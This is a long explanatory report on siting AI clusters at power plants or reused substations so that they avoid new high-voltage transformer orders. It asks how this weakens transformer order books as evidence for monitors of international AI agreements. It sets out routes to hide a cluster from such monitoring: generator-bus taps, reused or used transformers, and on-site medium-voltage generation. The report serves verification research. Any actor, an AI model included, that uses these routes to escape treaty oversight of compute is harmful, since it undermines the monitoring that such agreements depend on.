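# Siting AI clusters at power plants and existing substations without new transformer orders

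## How power reaches an AI cluster, and why transformer orders could reveal one

An AI cluster is a large group of specialized chips wired together to train or run AI models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a data center with 5,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, uses about 6 megawatts (MW), as much as some 5,500 American homes. At that ratio, a 150 MW site could power about 125,000 H100s.

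Power on that scale normally arrives over transmission lines, and the site needs high-voltage transformers to bring the voltage down. Here, "high-voltage" means that the transformer's higher-voltage side is at 69 kilovolts (kV) or above. Few factories make these transformers, and buyers often wait two years or more for delivery. Someone who could read the factories' order books might therefore learn of a cluster well before it started running, perhaps before construction began.

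Such evidence matters most to people who work on international agreements about AI. An agreement that limited large clusters would need a monitor, meaning a treaty body or government agency that looks for undeclared clusters. The order signal is the evidence of a planned cluster that a monitor could find in transformer makers' order books. It fails when a cluster gets its power without a new high-voltage transformer, whether at an operating power plant, at the substation of a closed plant, factory or mine, or from its own generators at a lower voltage. How badly it fails depends on which transformers are between the generator and the chips.

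### From the generator to the chip

Generators in a large power plant produce alternating current at roughly 13 to 26 kV, which is too low to carry much power very far. Power is voltage times current, so a lower-voltage line needs more current to carry the same power, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current.

Putting numbers on this takes one more quantity. Alternating-current equipment has to carry somewhat more than the useful power, mainly because voltage and current do not rise and fall exactly in step. Engineers call the total the apparent power and measure it in megavolt-amperes (MVA). The ratio of useful to apparent power is the power factor, about 0.95 for a data center, so a load of 150 MW needs 150 / 0.95, or about 158 MVA. In the three-phase system that grids use, the current in each wire is the apparent power divided by the voltage and by the square root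 of three:

- at 24 kV, 158,000 kVA / (1.732 × 24 kV) ≈ 3,800 amperes;
- at 230 kV, 158,000 kVA / (1.732 × 230 kV) ≈ 400 amperes.

In the same wire, the larger current would waste about 90 times as much power as heat.

A generator step-up transformer at the plant raises the voltage. It is sized to match the generator, at a few hundred MVA for a big gas turbine and more than 1,000 MVA for a large nuclear reactor, which often uses three single-phase units. The power then passes through the switchyard, the outdoor equipment that connects generators to transmission lines, and travels at 69 to 765 kV. Along the way, transformers owned by grid companies, commonly of several hundred MVA, link lines of different voltages.

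At the data center, a step-down transformer lowers the transmission voltage to medium voltage (above 1 kV and below 69 kV), usually 13.8 or 34.5 kV. One unit typically handles 50 to 150 MVA, so a large site has several. Cables carry the medium voltage around the site to distribution transformers of 2 or 3 MVA, which lower it to 415 or 480 volts. These transformers stand close to the computer halls because delivering 150 MW at 480 volts takes about 190,000 amperes, more than a single set of conductors could practically carry. Battery-backed units called uninterruptible power supplies bridge short outages, and the servers' own power supplies lower the voltage to about one volt at the chip.

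| Stage | Voltage | Current for 150 MW | Transformer at the end of the stage | Usual rating of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 13–26 kV | 3,800 A at 24 kV | Generator step-up | A few hundred to over 1,000 MVA |
| Transmission | 69–765 kV | 400 A at 230 kV | Step-down | 50–150 MVA |
| Distribution around the site | 13.8 or 34.5 kV | 6,600 or 2,600 A | Distribution | 2–3 MVA |
| Computer halls | 415 or 480 V | 190,000 A at 480 V, split among dozens of circuits | None | None |

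Only the step-up and step-down transformers in this chain count as high-voltage. An ordinary grid customer doesn't buy a generator or its step-up transformer, so the high-voltage transformers ordered for a new cluster are normally step-down units. Many of these are large power transformers, the industry's name for units of 100 MVA or more, which manufacturers usually build to order.

These transformers are much larger than the ones inside the data center. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026), a Johns Hopkins University study, gives an average of 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper per 1,000 MVA for conventional transformers. At that rate, a 100 MVA unit would contain roughly 100 tons of steel and nearly 7 tons of copper. By the study's separate figures for data center transformers, a 2.5 MVA unit needs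 a little over one ton of steel and 0.7 tons of copper.

The small units also sell in much larger numbers. Energy Central's *US data center electrical equipment market surges to $65B, reshaping industry dynamics* gives a forecast that the largest data center operators will need nearly 9,400 pad-mounted transformers by 2030, up from around 1,500 in 2025. These are the cabinet-sized kind that sits on a concrete slab. Every cluster needs distribution transformers, even one that has avoided the high-voltage kind, but so does every shopping center, so an order for a few dozen would be hard to notice.

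### Redundancy, and what else a substation contains

Data centers buy more transformer capacity than they use. A large transformer that fails can take years to replace, so designers plan for the loss of at least one. A 150 MW site might install three 80 MVA step-down transformers, 240 MVA in total, so that any two can carry its full load of 158 MVA. A more cautious owner might install two complete sets of 160 MVA each, or 320 MVA in total.

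This makes it somewhat harder to infer a site's load from its transformer order. An order for 240 MVA could mean 150 MW with a spare or about 228 MW without one, and a monitor who did not know the design would have to allow for both. Orders are therefore better evidence that a large load is coming than of its exact size.

The transformers stand in a substation with other equipment. Circuit breakers cut the current during a fault, and disconnect switches isolate equipment for maintenance. Rigid conductors called busbars join the incoming lines to the transformers, surge arresters absorb lightning strikes, and small instrument transformers feed the meters and the protective relays that trip the breakers. On the medium-voltage side, rows of switchgear divide the power among the cables to the computer halls.

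Some of this equipment is slow to arrive too. Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* reports delays for switchgear and insulators like those for transformers. But Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske's *Mind the gap* puts the average wait for switchgear in mid-2025 at 44 weeks, about a third of the wait for a power transformer. A developer who takes over a working substation may get all of this equipment, along with the line that feeds the substation.

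### What an order book could show

Large transformers are nearly one-off products. The Institute for Security and Technology reports in *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America's Grid* that only a handful of plants in North America make them, and that a unit built for one high-voltage system would rarely fit another. Because the units are so rarely interchangeable, utilities cannot afford to stockpile many. Only one American mill produces the specialized steel in their cores, according to Tuddenham (2026) in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*.

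Suppliers know a fair amount about their buyers. Hubbell, an American electrical equipment supplier, tracks its customers closely enough to report that data centers' purchases have risen 80% since 2025 (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). A transformer maker should know the site as well as the customer's industry, because it has to match the unit to a particular substation's voltages and layout and then arrange to move a hundred tons or more of machinery there.

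Transformer orders are useful as a signal mainly because the long wait for delivery forces developers to place them early. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*, from the industry newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), reports an average of 128 weeks from order to delivery, compared with roughly two years to construct a data center building. On those averages, a developer has to order the transformer about 24 weeks before construction starts to have it on site when the building is finished, and earlier still to leave time for installation and testing. Satellite images taken at that point would show an empty field. The newsletter also reports that developers order power equipment years before a project has a customer. Chevron, for instance, ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the agreement to sell their power to Microsoft.

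A monitor could probably keep up with legitimate orders for large transformers. The American Public Power Association, summarizing a 2026 report by the research firm Wood Mackenzie, gives a forecast that US data center capacity will grow from about 24 gigawatts (GW) in 2026 to 110 GW in 2030. If all 86 GW of growth came through new 100 MVA transformers, plus another 50% for redundancy, it would require roughly 1,400 units over four years. An office with a modest staff could match that many orders to declared sites one at a time, but it could not do the same for distribution transformers.

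Transformer orders have weaknesses as evidence of an AI cluster even when the cluster uses new equipment. The buyer is often a utility, which may order for a whole district without naming a data center. Data centers are also becoming common customers. The E&E News article *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* reports a forecast that they will make up 40% of the US power equipment market by 2030, up from less than 2% at the start of the decade. A transformer's specification also doesn't show whether it will supply an AI cluster or another kind of data center.

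Transformer orders could reveal only clusters of tens of megawatts and up. An ordinary medium-voltage utility line can supply the 6 MW that 5,000 H100s need, which is about 260 amperes at 13.8 kV.

The largest practical obstacle is probably access to order data. Equipment makers publish their total order books for investors but treat individual orders as commercial secrets. In their study of supply, Yao and Dvorkin found that detailed information on factory output and component sourcing was often proprietary or missing from public data, so they estimated equipment supply from the metals available to make it. A monitor would need makers' cooperation or a legal power to compel disclosure.

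### Lead times and supply in late 2026

The most recent findings on the US shortage come from a Johns Hopkins study published in a journal in November 2026. Tuddenham reports that the wait for a transformer has grown from about six months four years ago to over two years. If demand stays high, the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers by 2030 and 30% short of other critical grid equipment. In the researchers' model, a trade disruption that cut off up to 70% of materials from unstable trading partners would widen the transformer shortage to about 25%. An earlier version of the study, from April, put the shortage across all such equipment at about 28.5%, or some 270,000 MVA.

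The shortage depends a good deal on how fast demand grows. By Tuddenham's account of the study, transformer supply would hold if growth were modest. But in an interview for Trapnell (2026), *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, Dvorkin expected transformer shortages by 2030 even without the most aggressive growth. The estimates are based on copper, steel and nickel, so they are little guide to whether factories will have the workers and floor space to use the metal. The US Department of Energy attributes longer waits partly to trouble hiring and keeping skilled staff, along with material shortages and pent-up demand after the pandemic.

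The Johns Hopkins lead times do not separate step-up from step-down transformers. The newest averages that nearly do are Wood Mackenzie's for the second quarter of 2025. Boucher and colleagues report them as 143 weeks for generator step-up units and 128 weeks for power transformers, the class that includes step-down units. Both were slightly shorter than in the previous quarter. Global Data Center Hub was still quoting nearly identical numbers in August 2026, so its numbers may be out of date. More recent figures are less specific. According to the American Public Power Association, the 2026 Wood Mackenzie report puts lead times for critical components at 18 to 36 months, while pv magazine (2026) cites analysts at the accounting firm PwC who put high-capacity units at up to four years. A buyer who orders a large step-down transformer in December 2026 can probably expect to wait two to three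 years.

Demand for step-up transformers grew 274% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 116% for substation transformers, according to Wood Mackenzie data reported by pv magazine. Boucher and colleagues attribute the surge to solar and wind projects, each of which needs a step-up transformer to reach transmission voltage, so AI is not the main reason. A monitor who saw an order for a step-up transformer would first guess that it was for a solar farm, and would usually be right. Orders for step-down transformers are therefore a better place to look for clusters.

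Waits for transformers may shorten. Boucher and colleagues project that the shortage of step-up transformers will shrink from over 700 units in 2025 to 140 by 2030, as factories expand and support for renewable generation declines. This seems at odds with the Johns Hopkins forecast of an acute shortage by the same year, but the first projection counts units of a single type of transformer, while the second covers all transformers in terms of metal. If Wood Mackenzie is right and step-down units follow, a monitor would get less warning, because with a one-year lead time the order would come when the building was already half built.

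*Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus*, published in June 2026 by the American research organization RAND, identifies the critical electrical equipment that AI data centers need, the weak points in its supply, and the effect on the US grid's ability to meet AI demand by 2030. It covers data centers in front of the meter (ordinary grid customers), those behind the meter (connected on the customer's or generator's side of the point where the grid operator measures power), and off-grid sites with their own supply. It examines whether the equipment will arrive in time and does not cover detection, but its three categories are also useful to a monitor because a site's connection largely determines which transformers it has to buy.

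### Who has proposed using suppliers' records

AI verification researchers have suggested looking at suppliers, but they give the idea little weight. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the clearest proposal in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They point out that data centers have many specialized components besides chips, and that suppliers' public statements and privately disclosed documents could help reveal hidden sites. They list this among 15 supplementary mechanisms, all of which they consider either very limited in scope or clearly possible to get around. Their six main layers of verification rely instead on security features in chips, devices attached to chips, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

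They argue for keeping the weaker methods because evading one can expose the violator to another. In their example, a state hides a data center from satellites by building it underwater, but then has to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose staff might talk. The argument applies fairly well to transformers, since a developer who avoids ordering a new one by taking over an old substation has to deal with its owner and, usually, with the grid operator.

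Arms control offers a precedent for monitoring purchases. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes the procurement channel in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which Iran had to notify the UN Security Council and get its approval before a wide range of nuclear-related imports. Baker calls it the deal's one novel monitoring mechanism. The channel covered declared purchases by a single country that had agreed to it, which is much easier than searching worldwide for undeclared clusters.

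Customs records would be another source of the same information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes customs data, financial intelligence and energy monitoring among its ten methods. Its discussion of customs data mainly concerns AI hardware, such as a sudden surge in imports of graphics chips to one region, but the same records would also show transformers bought abroad. Imports made up an estimated 80% of US power transformer supply in 2025, according to Industrial News' *Can the US catch up to transformer demand?*. Customs records would not show transformers that a country makes for itself, as China does. Wasil and colleagues regard the methods that need no permission from the suspected state, including these three, as a valuable starting point with important limitations.

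Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking AI chips, with data centers second, because fewer than 20 factories make the chips and the chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. They also expect that developers will be able to train one model across many separate sites. Twenty clusters of 5,000 chips would each draw about 6 MW, which they think is too little for power use to reveal the clusters. It is also too little to require a high-voltage transformer. They still think an agreement would benefit from monitoring data center construction alongside chips. Transformer orders would add little if chip tracking worked perfectly, but they could serve as a check on it, because a large order with no declared cluster to explain it would be a reason to ask where the chips were going.

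Power equipment has, if anything, received less attention since. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight verification proposals into categories, from inspecting chip factories to monitoring researchers' employment. No category covers makers of power equipment, even though Baker and colleagues' report is one of the eight proposals. The paper mentions sales records only in passing, as one of several sources that might help locate a facility.

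Two of these works mention kinds of sites where transformer orders would not reveal a cluster, though both discuss them in terms of electricity use. Wasil and colleagues list placing a data center in a power plant as a way around energy monitoring. Scher and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data center. Both kinds of site normally have high-voltage transformers already.

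## What it means to avoid a new transformer order

The argument that transformer orders could reveal AI clusters has four premises:

1. A large cluster needs high-voltage transformers.
2. Those transformers have to be new.
3. A monitor can see the order for them.
4. A monitor can connect the order to a cluster.

The order signal fails at any site where one of these is false.

### How well the premises hold

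Whether a cluster needs a high-voltage transformer depends mostly on its size. A grid-connected cluster of several hundred megawatts does, but agreements could cover much smaller ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 20 kilowatts, less than a small restaurant might. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. A 20 MW site on a 34.5 kV line could power about 17,000 H100s, but with chips two years more advanced, it would provide the computing capacity of about 43,000.

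Some much larger sites can also do without high-voltage transformers. A developer who generates power on site at 13.8 kV can send it directly to the distribution transformers. In principle, a developer can also do this with power taken from a plant's generator before it reaches the step-up transformer.

Developers are least likely to need new transformers at closed power stations, factories and mines, where suitable units may be standing idle. They can also avoid a new order if they find a used transformer for sale.

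Makers often announce large orders, so some are visible without access to order books. Evertiq's *Hyosung secures $287 million US orders for UHV transformers* (2026) reports that the South Korean manufacturer Hyosung Heavy Industries announced contracts with two major American technology companies. The contracts cover $163 million of 765 kV transformers and $124 million of 345 kV transformers for new AI data centers. Buyers disclose less about their orders. Bloomberg (2026) asked data center companies about their supply problems and where they bought their electrical equipment, and most declined to comment.

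Connecting an order to a particular cluster is harder. Hyosung named neither customer and placed the data centers only in the "northern and southern regions" of the United States. A framework contract can be even vaguer. 이 (2026), in *HD현대일렉, 글로벌 빅테크 기업에 1.1조 규모 전력인프라 공급*, reports that HD Hyundai Electric will supply an unnamed technology company with up to 1.12 trillion won of equipment for North American data centers. About half of that is distribution equipment. The customer will place orders in stages to match its construction schedule, with deliveries running to 2028. A monitor who saw only the framework contract would know that one company was building on a large scale but could not identify the sites.

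Other announcements are more specific. Transformer Technology's *PTT Delivers Transformer for Texas Data Center Project* (2026) reports the installation of a 225 MVA, 138 kV transformer, the fourth identical unit at the site. Together the four could supply 855 MW, or about 640 MW with one held as a spare. These details would help identify an undeclared cluster, but the announcement came after installation, when the buildings were probably already visible to satellites.

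Outsiders have sometimes linked equipment to a named cluster. Popular Information's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appears to have gotten around the transformer shortage with Chinese components. But the public already knew about that supercomputer, and it is harder to find an unknown cluster by starting from a purchase. Locating chips is similarly difficult. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but its catalog of data centers, which covers only large and visible ones, accounts for 15% of the chips.

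The routes that the following sections examine mostly undermine the first two premises:

| Route | Premise that can fail | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting at an operating power plant | The cluster needs high-voltage transformers, or they have to be new | The cluster takes power at the generator's voltage, or the plant has a suitable transformer to spare |
| Taking over the substation of a closed plant, factory or mine | The transformers have to be new | The old transformers are usable and large enough |
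| Generating on site at medium voltage | The cluster needs high-voltage transformers | The site never raises its power to 69 kV or more |

A data center beside a power plant may meet neither condition in the first row. If it connects at a 230 kV switchyard, it needs step-down transformers like any other large site.

### Five cases that look alike

A claim that a developer avoided the wait for a transformer could refer to any of five situations. Only the first two in this table involve no purchase of a high-voltage transformer.

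| Situation | What someone buys for the cluster | What makers' order books would contain |
|---|---|---|
| The site needs no high-voltage transformer | Medium-voltage equipment only | No high-voltage order |
| The developer reuses a transformer in place | Repairs, perhaps | Only the original order, often decades old |
| The developer buys a used, refurbished, spare or mobile unit | An existing transformer | An old order in another owner's name |
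| The developer ordered a new unit years earlier | A new transformer | An order that may predate the choice of site |
| Someone else, such as a utility, orders a new unit | A new transformer | A recent order in the other buyer's name |

Crusoe, the company building a 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI's use, shows how easily ordering transformers early can be confused with reusing old ones. It won the contract by promising to power part of the campus within a year of starting construction. Bloomberg attributes its speed to early equipment orders. A trade magazine's summary of the same article, Transformer Technology's *Bloomberg* (2026), adds that Crusoe has also refurbished old transformers from closed power plants. Both methods shorten the wait, but only the early orders would count as new orders for a factory.

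Ordering early can give a monitor more warning, but the buyer may not yet have chosen a site for the transformer. A company with several projects can buy transformers for common voltages and decide later where each will go. An order from 2021 preceded the data center at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, so a monitor who checked only orders from the year or two before the site opened could have missed it.

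When a utility buys the transformer, a monitor would need the utility's planning documents or its agreement with the customer to learn what the transformer was for.

### Avoiding the queue, the charges or the equipment

Developers who say they are bypassing the grid may, for example, be avoiding the interconnection queue, where projects wait for a grid operator to study whether the network can handle them. They may also be avoiding the transmission charge, which customers pay toward the cost of the high-voltage network. A monitor cannot tell from either one whether the site needs a new transformer.

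A data center behind a power plant's meter might avoid some transmission charges because the grid operator's meter does not record its consumption. But if it takes power from the plant's switchyard at 230 kV, it still needs step-down transformers. A data center in a former smelter could already have transformers but pay the same charges as any other grid customer. A site that never connects to the grid can avoid both the queue and the charges. Whether it needs high-voltage transformers depends on how far it has to move the power and at what voltage.

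Developers who reuse a closed coal plant's grid connection may still need to order transformers. Fortune (2025) describes the grid interconnections at Homer City, a Pennsylvania plant that closed in 2023, as "invaluable" to the developers who plan an AI data center campus there. A very large new gas plant will power the campus. Its generators will need step-up transformers if they connect to the transmission system, and the coal plant's old transformers may not match them. The existing connection could still save the developers years of waiting for the grid operator.

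RAND found weaknesses in the supply of electrical equipment for all three kinds of project it studied, including those behind the meter and off the grid. Building off the grid therefore does not necessarily allow a developer to avoid the equipment shortage.

### When a developer can reuse a transformer in place

An old transformer has to meet several requirements before it can supply a cluster, starting with its voltages. Its higher voltage has to match the line that feeds the site. Adjustable connections called taps can correct for small differences, usually of several percent, but they cannot make a 138 kV unit work on a 230 kV line. A mismatch on the lower-voltage side is easier to fix. If the transformer delivers 13.8 kV and the data center distributes power at 34.5 kV, the developer can add transformers between the two. Those count as medium-voltage equipment, so buying them does not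 create the kind of order a monitor would look for.

The transformer also has to carry the load, and a single unit can have several ratings depending on how it is cooled. A 138/13.8 kV generator step-up transformer on Refound, an online marketplace for used power equipment, has three:

- 60 MVA when its oil and the surrounding air circulate naturally;
- 80 MVA when fans blow air over the radiators;
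- 100 MVA when pumps also drive the oil.

At a power factor of 0.95, transformers rated at 60, 80 and 100 MVA can supply 57, 76 and 95 MW. Two 100 MVA units could supply 190 MW together, but only 95 MW if the owner wants either one to be able to take over from the other. A factory that worked one shift a day gave its transformers time to cool at night. An AI cluster may run close to full load around the clock, so its owner has less room to exceed the rating for a few hours. If the transformers are too small for the planned cluster, the developer can still reuse them by building a smaller one.

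A transformer's condition also matters, because heat and moisture gradually weaken the paper insulation around its windings, and replacing that insulation means largely rebuilding the unit. Engineers test the insulation electrically and check the oil for dissolved gases, which can indicate overheating or electrical discharges inside the tank. Refound expects sellers to have both kinds of test results and the manufacturer's nameplate on file. A transformer that has stood unused for years may have absorbed moisture, so its age alone is a poor guide to whether it will work.

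A transformer in good condition may already be needed for something else. The substation at a closed mill might still supply a neighboring town, and a power plant needs its step-up transformer whenever it sends the generator's full output to the grid. A second transformer that looks idle may be the backup for the first. A monitor who added up the nameplate ratings in a substation would therefore overestimate the capacity available to a cluster.

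Finally, the developer needs the legal right to draw power. Interconnection rights belong to a particular point on the grid and are separate from ownership of the equipment there. They may also cover only sending power to the grid or only drawing it. A retired 1,000 MW power station might have had permission to send out its full output but to draw only 30 MW, enough to run pumps and fans during startup. A buyer could own the station's transformers, large enough for a huge cluster, and still have to apply to the grid operator as a new customer. Rights can also lapse after a closure, depending on local rules.

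### Replacement orders

Reusing a transformer in place sometimes causes an order elsewhere. Suppose a foundry draws 90 MW through two 100 MVA transformers, either of which could carry the whole load. An AI developer buys the site and its substation, and the foundry moves 40 miles away, where it orders two new 100 MVA transformers. The developer has enough power for a cluster of roughly 75,000 H100s and has not bought a high-voltage transformer.

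The order for 200 MVA still exists, but it is in the foundry's name and for its new address. A monitor who looked only for data center customers would ignore it, but one who asked why an established foundry suddenly needed two more transformers, and what had happened to its old ones, could find the cluster. If the foundry wanted to keep working until the move, it would have to order the replacements a couple of years in advance, which would give the monitor about as much warning as an order from the developer.

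If the foundry has closed for good, it never places the replacement order. Its customers may buy from other foundries with spare capacity, or from a new one in another country, where any transformer order would then be placed. A foundry that moves could also buy used transformers for its new site. These possibilities make sites whose former users have gone out of business a more serious gap than sites whose users have moved.

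When a cluster is sited at a power plant, a monitor usually can't trace a replacement transformer order back to it. If a nuclear plant starts selling 500 MW to a data center, the grid's other customers may eventually need 500 MW from somewhere else. That power could come from a new gas plant three years later or a dozen solar farms in neighboring states, each of which would need step-up transformers. But growing demand or another plant's retirement could have led to the same orders, so the monitor would have little reason to connect them to the data center.

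Selling a spare transformer can also lead to a new order. A utility that sells its only backup has to order another or accept a greater risk of a long outage.

### The market in used, spare and mobile transformers

Developers have a strong reason to look for used equipment. The research firm STL Partners estimates that each month of delay costs a data center developer about $14.2 million, according to a sponsored article in Power Magazine. If only a transformer were holding up a project, getting it a year sooner would be worth about $170 million, many times the price of a new one. The article's sponsor has an interest in making delay look expensive, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were several times too high.

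It is unclear how many large transformers are resold this way. Crusoe's refurbished units show that AI developers take part in the market, but not how much capacity they have found there. Besides the 100 MVA unit, Refound lists a 50 MVA, 115/34.5 kV transformer that has never been energized. Some of the site's listings may be samples, so they are weak evidence of what a buyer could get. Both units are ordinary sizes for a substation, and the 50 MVA one could supply a cluster of about 40,000 H100s. Larger units are probably harder to resell, because they are difficult to move and few other sites need the same combination of voltages.

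The 50 MVA transformer came from the Prolec GE factory in Monterrey, Mexico, and according to its listing, it was originally ordered for a project that was never approved. A monitor with access to the factory's books would therefore find its order under the canceled project's name. The monitor could follow up on cancellations to find out where such transformers went.

A used transformer can arrive much sooner than a new one, since the buyer waits only for testing, repairs and transport. That probably takes months in most cases, although a unit that needs new windings could take much longer. Transformer Technology reports that AI companies increasingly want equipment in less than 18 months, while large new units can take up to five years to arrive. Used units are one of the few ways to meet that deadline.

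Utilities keep spare transformers for emergencies, and some have agreed to share them. In *Petition of New York State Electric & Gas Corporation*, the New York utilities NYSEG and RG&E ask state regulators for permission to join the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, an industry arrangement for transferring spares between utilities. An AI developer could not use the program to buy a spare. But the petition shows that transfers of large utility transformers can require state approval, which creates a public record.

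Utilities also own mobile transformers, which arrive on trailers and can restore service within days of a failure. Road weight limits keep most of them to a few tens of MVA. A 40 MVA unit could power a cluster of about 30,000 H100s while the developer waited for a permanent transformer. The manufacturer would still have a record of the order for the permanent transformer, so a mobile unit usually keeps a cluster from showing up in transformer orders only if it is never replaced.

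No single body keeps a register of all these transformers. Grid planners have some of the information because a mandatory North American reliability standard requires them to study the consequences when a lack of spares could leave the grid without major equipment that takes a year or more to replace. PJM (2026), which operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, asked its transmission owners about their spares for this purpose in May. Espino's *TPL-001-5.1 Spare Equipment Strategy* links the requirement to regulators' growing attention to large new loads such as data centers. These records could help a monitor notice that a utility's spare had disappeared, but they would be much less useful for a transformer owned by a smelter or a mine.

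Customs records could cover most new transformers, because most are imported, but not a used one that moves from Ohio to Texas. The refurbishing shop or the company that hauled the unit may have the best evidence of a private sale. The original maker might also learn of the sale if the new owner asked for drawings or spare parts.

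## Connecting at an operating power plant: where the cable is attached

An operating power plant already has some of the largest transformers on the grid, but they raise voltage for export, and a cluster needs the opposite. Whether a cluster at the plant needs new transformers depends on where its cable joins the plant's wiring. It could join at three places:

| Connection point | Voltage | Plausible load | New high-voltage transformers | Main limits |
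|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own bus, before the step-up transformer | 13–26 kV | Tens of MW, more in principle | Not necessarily | Fault current, and supply when the generator stops |
| High-voltage switchyard, after the step-up transformer | 69–765 kV | Hundreds of MW to over 1,000 MW | Yes, step-down units | Grid capacity and space for new breakers |
| Auxiliary or start-up transformer | About 4–14 kV on the lower side | A few tens of MW at most | No, if there is spare capacity | The plant's own need for the transformer |

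### At the generator's own voltage

A generator sends its output to the step-up transformer along heavy conductors called a bus. Larger units use an isolated-phase bus, in which each conductor runs inside its own grounded metal tube, making a short circuit between conductors very unlikely. A data center that taps the bus receives medium voltage, which it can feed to distribution transformers built for that voltage.

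The best-documented example is Greenidge, a gas-fired plant in Dresden, New York, with a single 107 MW generator. State grid operator NYISO's *Engineering Fees Reimbursement Agreement* (2019), a filing with federal energy regulators, describes the plan. Greenidge would add a tap to the isolated-phase bus to supply new switchgear for an onsite data center. Relay logic would prevent the data center from ever drawing power from the grid. A meter on the high-voltage side of the step-up transformer would record the plant's net output, and another on the new switchgear would record the data center's consumption.

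The data center was a bitcoin mine. In its December 2021 reply to questions from Senator Elizabeth Warren, Greenidge described a project of about 1 MW in 2019 and another of about 20 MW in 2020. By the time of the letter, Greenidge had about 50 MW of mining capacity, nearly all of it at Dresden. The mine had used 64% of the electricity the plant generated over the previous 12 months. It is fairly safe to infer that the whole 50 MW ran through the tap, although the design and the load come from separate documents. The same power could supply about 42,000 H100s.

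At 13.8 kV, a 50 MW load draws about 2,200 amperes, which ordinary medium-voltage switchgear can carry. The largest standard circuits carry about 4,000 amperes, or roughly 90 MW at that voltage, so a bigger cluster would need several circuits.

Fault current is a harder limit. When a short circuit occurs on the tap, current rushes in from the generator on one side and from the grid, through the step-up transformer, on the other. Suppose a 120 MVA generator runs at 13.8 kV, with a full-load current of about 5,000 amperes. With typical values for the equipment's opposition to current (15% for the generator and 10% for the transformer), the two contributions are:

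- from the generator, 5,000 / 0.15 ≈ 33,000 amperes;
- from the grid, 5,000 / 0.10 = 50,000 amperes.

The total of about 83,000 amperes exceeds the roughly 63,000 that the strongest common switchgear of this class can interrupt. Engineers can reduce the current by adding a reactor, which is a current-limiting coil, or by putting a transformer between the bus and the data center. The problem grows with the size of the generator, and a tap on a 1,000 MW nuclear unit would have to withstand several times as much current.

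A transformer on the tap could also raise the voltage to 34.5 kV for distribution around a large site. It would count as medium-voltage equipment, but a 100 MVA unit is a big, custom-built machine, and the factories that make high-voltage transformers would be likely suppliers. A monitor who searched order books by MVA as well as by voltage could find it.

EPRI (2025), the research institute of the US electric power industry, examined ways to connect large loads behind the meter at nuclear plants. It recommends only connections on the high-voltage side of the step-up transformer, none at generator voltage. It also calls for studies of short circuits, protection, stability, the plant's offsite power supply, and load rejection (the generator's response when a large load suddenly disconnects).

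That leaves smaller gas, coal and hydroelectric units as the most likely sites for a generator-voltage connection. Two other plants in Pennsylvania, the 85 MW Scrubgrass and the 80 MW Panther Creek, may already have had one. Utility Dive reports that Stronghold installed bitcoin mines at the power plants it bought, including these two, and chose between mining and selling power depending on which paid more. Mines of that size could run from the generator bus, but their location alone doesn't prove that they did. The evidence for generator-voltage supply therefore covers only loads of tens of megawatts. Taps on several generators might supply a cluster of several hundred megawatts, but that is an extrapolation.

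### When the generator stops

If a data center connects between the generator and the step-up transformer, the power it takes from the generator doesn't pass through the transformer. With 50 MW going to the mine, Greenidge's transformer would carry about 56 MW at full output instead of 106 MW, ignoring the plant's own use. The freed capacity is useful if the generator trips (shuts down suddenly), because a transformer works in both directions and can step grid power down to the generator's voltage to supply the data center.

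This works only if the plant has a breaker or switch between the generator and the tap. Many plants have none and disconnect the generator and its transformer together by opening breakers in the switchyard, which would also cut off the data center.

Reverse flow is an old idea at nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item B-53* concerns a 1970s proposal for the McGuire plant in North Carolina. After a turbine trip, a switch would isolate the generator from the step-up transformer, so the transformer could carry grid power to the plant's own pumps and other equipment. Those loads are tens of megawatts. A data center of several hundred megawatts could still be within the transformer's rating, but it would be harder to keep at a steady voltage, because the generator normally regulates voltage and operators usually have to de-energize a step-up transformer before changing its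 taps.

The grid also has to be able to supply the load if the plant trips. In the Greenidge example, a trip would turn a 56 MW export into a 50 MW import. The total change of 106 MW is the same as if the plant had been exporting all its output, so the disturbance to the wider grid would be no larger. But the local lines would have to deliver 50 MW to a site that normally exports power, and the owner would need the right to draw it.

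Greenidge avoided these problems by ruling out grid supply, so its mine stopped whenever the generator did. Bitcoin miners can tolerate that. An AI developer might accept it for training, which can resume from a saved copy of the model, but probably not for a service with customers. Outages can also be long. In November 2025 a switchgear failure and fire cut power to the entire Dresden facility, and Greenidge did not resume normal operations until December 9, about two weeks later.

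The company now wants to host AI at Dresden and is asking for grid power. Greenidge's *Power and Capacity Revenue More than Doubles Year-Over-Year to $18.7 Million* (2026) reports that the company has received a proposed interconnection agreement from the local utility, NYSEG, for 60 MW of "non-curtailable" power, which the utility could not ask it to give up when demand is high. GridInfo's *Greenidge Generation LLC* lists the plant's grid voltage as 115 kV, so the AI data center could need new step-down transformers, although the existing step-up transformer should be large enough to carry 60 MW in reverse.

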